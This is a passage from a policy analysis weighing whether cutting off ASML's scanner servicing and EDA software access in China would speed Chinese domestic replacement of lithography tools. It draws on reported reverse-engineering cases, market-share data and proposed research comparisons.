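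For this to happen, Aishengna would have to read the data after ASML left. If a scanner encrypts the data, or records the most useful measurements only when ASML's diagnostic software is running, the Chinese engineers would first have to break the encryption or write their own software. The scanners' owners would also have to cooperate. They include competing chipmakers, and machine data can reveal how much a factory produces and how well its process works. Beijing could press them to share it.

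The engineer's argument also depends on whether ASML's presence prevents this learning now. The factories own their scanners and could already take one apart. Some have partly done so, replacing wafer stages and lenses without ASML's help. A factory that still relies on ASML has a reason to respect its conditions, and would lose that reason if the service contract ended. But one cooperative owner with a spare scanner would be enough to copy the hardware, so the argument is stronger for data from the whole fleet than for individual parts.

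The hardest condition is that data and dismantled parts would be enough to build a competitive machine. The engineer writes that there are no shortcuts in lithography and that Chinese attempts to copy scanners the way they copy other chipmaking tools have failed for nearly two decades. The cause could be a lack of machine data, as the engineer believes, or it could mainly be the difficulty of making the lenses and stages precisely enough, which data from a finished scanner would not solve.

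The engineer's example of Nikon, which can't get its immersion scanners into advanced factories, fits the idea that experience inside factories matters as much as the machine. But Nikon has to compete with ASML for every customer. After a service ban, a Chinese toolmaker would have a protected market, and its customers might accept a worse machine because they had no choice.

This objection applies mainly to the MATCH Act's servicing ban, and much less to a control on software that would let ASML's engineers stay.

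### Copying without a cut-off, and the value of lost output

Supporters of a ban can answer that Chinese engineers are already copying ASML's machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV scanner by reverse engineering. They completed it early in 2025, while ASML was still servicing its DUV scanners in China. ASML has admitted that an employee in China stole data about its EUV technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026).

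These cases show that continued servicing does not prevent copying. They also partly support the engineer's view, because the Shenzhen team depended on people who had worked for ASML. A service ban would put many of ASML's Chinese field engineers out of work at once, and Aishengna would be an obvious employer.

The other reply is that the output China loses in the meantime matters more. The 25 scanners Aishengna hopes to build by the end of 2027 equal about 7 percent of the 343 immersion scanners delivered to China. Suppose a service ban cut the fleet's useful output by 20 percent, the equivalent of 69 machines, and also led Aishengna to build 40 scanners a year instead of 20. The extra 20 a year would take about three and a half years to make up the loss, even if each were as good as ASML's. A government might accept that trade-off if it thinks the next three years of AI chip production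 are decisive, but might not if it cares more about who dominates chipmaking in 2035.

The engineer rejects estimates that China will be able to make the restricted immersion scanners by 2030. If those estimates are right, waiting gives ASML only a few more years of control over the fleet. If the engineer is right, a cut-off would reduce output for a few years but risk a long-lasting lead.

A control on software alone could turn out worse than a full ban. Its effect on installed scanners would be small at first, but Chinese customers might respond to the threat of further restrictions as much as to the damage already done. *内生外延双轮驱动，EDA 龙头全流程覆盖将近* (2025), another broker's note, makes this argument about ECAD, saying that the 2025 halt ended quickly but the uncertainty pushed Chinese companies to speed up their own development. Empyrean's sales do not yet support this.

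### Separating the effect of a cut-off from Chinese policy

China was paying for replacements long before it faced these restrictions. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that the state has put $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. Li (2026) reported in *China's DUV shock* that Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. That was after the first US chip rules of October 2022, but no government had banned ASML from servicing its scanners in China.

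CSIS nevertheless argues that export controls led Chinese chipmakers to buy more domestic tools, which subsidies alone could not do. Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, because chipmakers preferred better foreign machines. Their share rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, which CSIS attributes largely to customers' fear of losing foreign supplies. An earlier CSET analysis also found that restrictions had "almost certainly" contributed to demand for Chinese tools.

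But Beijing was pushing chipmakers in the same direction. Tom's Hardware reported that the government unofficially requires them to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. This rule could raise the Chinese share even if every foreign vendor offered full support. The rule may itself be a response to US controls, which would make the controls partly responsible for its effects.

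Comparing types of tool gives only weak evidence on whether a cut-off speeds replacement. Chinese companies gained share in etching and deposition, where American vendors had stopped supporting advanced factories, but their share remained negligible in lithography, where ASML stayed. The loss of vendors may explain this difference, but lithography is also much harder to copy. In 2025 Chinese firms lost share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools, which US rules restrict less. However, CSET found that they had gained share in several of those categories between 2019 and 2024, so the loss in 2025 is weak evidence that replacement is slower where restrictions are lighter.

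Researchers could learn more by comparing Chinese factories that make the same chips under the same subsidies and purchasing rules, to see whether those that lost American support bought more Chinese tools and software than those that kept it. Records of spare parts and service contracts would help separate the effect of losing support from the effect of losing new machines.

Some customers' software keys happened to expire during the five weeks of restrictions in 2025, while others' keys had months left. If losing access causes companies to switch, the first group should have moved more of its work to Chinese tools by 2027 or 2028 than the second. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have the renewal records needed to check this, and BIS could ask for them before deciding whether to block keys again.
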